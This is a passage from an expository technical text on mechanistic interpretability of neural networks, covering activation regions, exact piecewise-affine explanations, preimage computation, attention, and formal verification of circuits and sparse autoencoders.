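Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs internally, usually describes a network in terms of neurons or directions in activation space. But a single neuron may respond to unrelated things, such as animal faces and car bodies. The effect of moving along a direction can also change with distance, because the movement turns other neurons on or off. In the parabola network, the inputs 10 and 20 lie in the same direction from zero, but the network's function bends between them, so a different formula applies to each.

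In 2022, Black, Sharkey and colleagues at Conjecture proposed describing networks by their activation regions instead, an approach they called the polytope lens. The network is affine inside each region, so a direction has the same effect throughout it. Neighbouring regions differ in the activation state of only one neuron and usually have similar affine maps. A feature would then be a group of nearby regions that transform their inputs in similar ways. The researchers tested three predictions on GPT-2 and the image classifier InceptionV1.

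| Prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small parts of activation space have one meaning | Cluster activations, or their on/off patterns | Most activation clusters had one theme, such as a type of animal or DNA strings. Clustering the patterns also grouped similar examples |
| Boundaries are denser between classes | Count the neurons that differ between two images, per unit of distance | Denser between classes. The gap was small but clearer in later layers |
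| Scaling an activation changes its meaning where it crosses many boundaries | Scale activations up and down | Boundaries were dense near the origin, but many class changes occurred further out, where boundaries were sparse |

The clusters are weak evidence for regions in particular. Any fairly smooth function gives similar outputs for nearby activations, so we would expect nearby activations to have similar meanings whatever the boundaries look like. Most of the directions that a standard factorisation method found in GPT-2 also had a single meaning. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs, so the on/off patterns only approximate what that function does.

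Black and colleagues were unsure whether regions are worth the extra complexity, mainly because regions had not given them features that one could understand separately and then combine. A preimage groups regions by the outputs they lead to, however different their patterns are, so one doesn't have to decide what counts as similar. But it doesn't solve the problem of finding separate features.

### One exact formula per input

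Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, use regions to explain individual predictions. Their method, Re3, runs the network on an input and records which ReLUs are on. It then multiplies out the weights. For two hidden layers with the recorded patterns in the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$, the inputs affect the scores through

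$$A = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.$$

For the small network from the earlier sections at $(1, -1)$, this gives $y_1 = 0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, so each input contributes 0.5 to a score of 1. This result is exact, unlike the approximations from popular tools that fit a simple model to the network's predictions near the input. Computing it takes only a few matrix multiplications.

But the formula holds only inside one region. For a spam filter with three hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, about 3,680 training emails fell into 1,981 regions, an average of fewer than two per region. The test emails fell into 507 regions, 235 of which contained no training email. Reading the formula for one email therefore reveals very little about how the filter treats the next one.

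Barua and colleagues also estimate how far an input can move before its formula stops applying. In a test set of 30 iris flowers with standardised measurements, they estimate that 7 flowers (23.3%) could move by 0.5 in a network with two hidden layers, and 2 (6.7%) in a network with three. The distances are exact only for the first hidden layer. For a neuron in a later layer, the method measures distance in the activations that enter that layer, and the earlier layers may amplify a small change in the input. The true safe distances could therefore be shorter.

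### Too many pieces to read

The spam filter has only 28 hidden neurons. If its behaviour already takes thousands of formulas to describe, no one will understand a large network from a list of regions or polyhedra, however exact the list is.

Olah argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that nobody can understand a large network by examining its behaviour across the whole input space, because the volume of that space grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Programmers face the same problem when they reverse-engineer software, and they succeed because the code is a short description of behaviour over a huge space. A network's parameters are also a finite description, but Olah argues that to understand them we have to break the activations into parts that we can understand independently, like the variables of a program.

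Olah mentions avoiding the problem by studying either toy networks with few inputs or a small neighbourhood of one input. Work on preimages has mostly done one or the other. The collision-avoidance networks have few inputs, and the image results cover changes to one picture.

A preimage can still be short when the behaviour is simple. The parabola query gave two intervals, and the approximate rules for the cart-pole controller had two inequalities per action. When the list is too long to read, a program can still answer questions about it. For a collision-avoidance network, the program could reflect the preimage of "strong left" and compare it with that of "strong right", which would reveal every place where the network breaks the symmetry between the two sides. The analyst has to think of the question first, but doesn't have to guess where in the input space to look.

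Olah's approach may scale better, but it relies on a person's account of what a feature means, which can be wrong and comes with no proof. The two approaches are therefore suited to different jobs.

### Layers and parts

A modular analysis cuts a network between layers, but the steps of the network's computation may not match its layers. A meaningful operation may span several layers or share a layer with many unrelated operations. The preimage at a hidden layer is then a joint condition on all of that layer's neurons, and it doesn't identify what any of them represents.

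Olah argues that a program written as one giant function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables is far harder. On this view, splitting a network between layers makes it easier to understand only once we have meaningful features.

The target of a backward computation can also be a condition on a hidden layer. If someone has found a meaningful direction $w$ in that layer, we can pull the half-space $w \cdot h \ge t$ back through the earlier layers like any other target. The result is the set of inputs for which the feature $w \cdot h$ is at least $t$. In the small network, $q - 5p > 0$ is such a condition, and its preimage is the set of inputs that the network assigns to class 2. We can then use the preimage to check whether a proposed name for the feature fits, but somebody still has to find the direction first.

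### Inputs nobody will meet

Almost all the images in an image classifier's preimage for a label such as "dog" look like static. A person who looked through them would learn little about dogs or about the classifier's mistakes.

One remedy is to compute the preimage only within a region around real images, as Björklund and colleagues do. Another would be to put an image generator in front of the classifier and compute the target's preimage through both. This would give a set of generator inputs that produce fairly realistic images, but it would miss any real image the generator can't produce. Neither remedy makes the set small. Olah once favoured studying only realistic inputs, but notes that moving any object into a photograph from any side gives another realistic photograph, so even realistic images vary in a very large number of ways.

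Sometimes the strange inputs are the important ones. The parabola network's errors lay far outside its training data, and the 3 that became a 6 revealed a defect in the first layer. An attacker who can upload files also isn't limited to images a camera would record. But if a sensor has known physical limits, excluding impossible readings loses nothing.

### Attention

The exact method works only for networks that are affine on each of finitely many regions. Attention layers do not have this property because they compute scores from products of activations, turn the scores into weights with a softmax, and use the weights to average values that also depend on the input.

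A tiny example is enough to show the effect. Suppose an attention layer averages two positions with scores 0 and $x_1$ and values 0 and $x_2$. The second position has weight $1/(1 + e^{-x_1})$, so the output is at least 1 exactly when

$$x_2 \ge 1 + e^{-x_1}.$$

Attention gives this preimage a curved edge, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it exactly, but linear inequalities can still approximate it from outside and inside. The curve lies above its tangent at $x_1 = 0$, so the half-plane $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2$ contains the whole preimage. For $x_1$ between 0 and 1, the curve lies below the line through its endpoints, so every point in that range with $x_2 \ge 2 - 0.632x_1$ belongs to the preimage.

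With many positions and layers, these bounds can become too loose to be useful. It is unclear what size of transformer anyone has bounded a preimage for. The largest networks in the work on PREMAP2 are convolutional. Language adds another problem because a model receives each word piece as a vector from a fixed list, but a preimage computed with linear bounds also contains all the vectors in between, which correspond to no text.

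### Checking interpretations with a verifier

Two papers from 2026 combine interpretability with formal verification. Both start from an existing explanation and use a verifier to check to what extent it holds.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, do this for circuits, which are parts of a network thought to account for particular behaviours. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing everything outside it to constant values and comparing its outputs with the network's on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with shared inputs, and use α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs differ by at most $\delta$ for every input in a region.

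In the small network, for example, the neuron $v_2$ is always off on the box $1 \le x_1 \le 2$, $-2 \le x_2 \le 0.25$, so the circuit without it matches the network exactly there. At $(0, 1)$, outside the box, $v_2$ is 0.1 and the circuit gives a different answer. Unlike a layer, a circuit can include any selection of neurons, so this approach partly addresses the objection that layers are the wrong parts to analyse.

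Hadad and colleagues also prove results about circuit size. A method that removes components one at a time can stop too early. If two components cancel each other out, removing either one breaks the circuit, even though removing both does no harm. In their tests on vision models, circuits chosen by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

Ladner and Althoff (2026) study language models in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Interpretability researchers often train a replacement network whose neurons have readable labels, then use those labels to describe what the original model does. One common kind, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features.

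These descriptions can be fragile. In one example, a sentence activated features about cultivating a pathogen, but after a small rewording the strongest features were about workplace culture. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, replacing one word with a synonym kept about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features the same at the worst layer. A full paraphrase kept about two. Part of this instability comes from the model itself, since its predicted next word changed for 21% of the single-word replacements.

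Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between the replacement and the original over a continuous set of activations. The bound was larger in later layers, but attacks also produced larger differences there, so loose bounds were not the only cause. At layer 6, training the autoencoder with verification in mind reduced the proved bound by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest.

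These are forward results for one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff build each layer's set around activations from sampled rewordings, so their bounds don't yet cover everything the earlier layers could produce. They propose closing this gap by proving that each block's output set fits inside the next block's input set. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the sets they can currently handle are about five times too small for this.

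The same replacement networks could supply targets for a backward analysis. In a sparse autoencoder with ReLUs, a feature is active exactly when one linear inequality on the layer's activations holds, so its target set is a half-space that already has a label. For the "pathogen" feature, the preimage would be the set of all inputs that activate it. Even approximating that set would require working backward through every attention layer before the layer the autoencoder reads.
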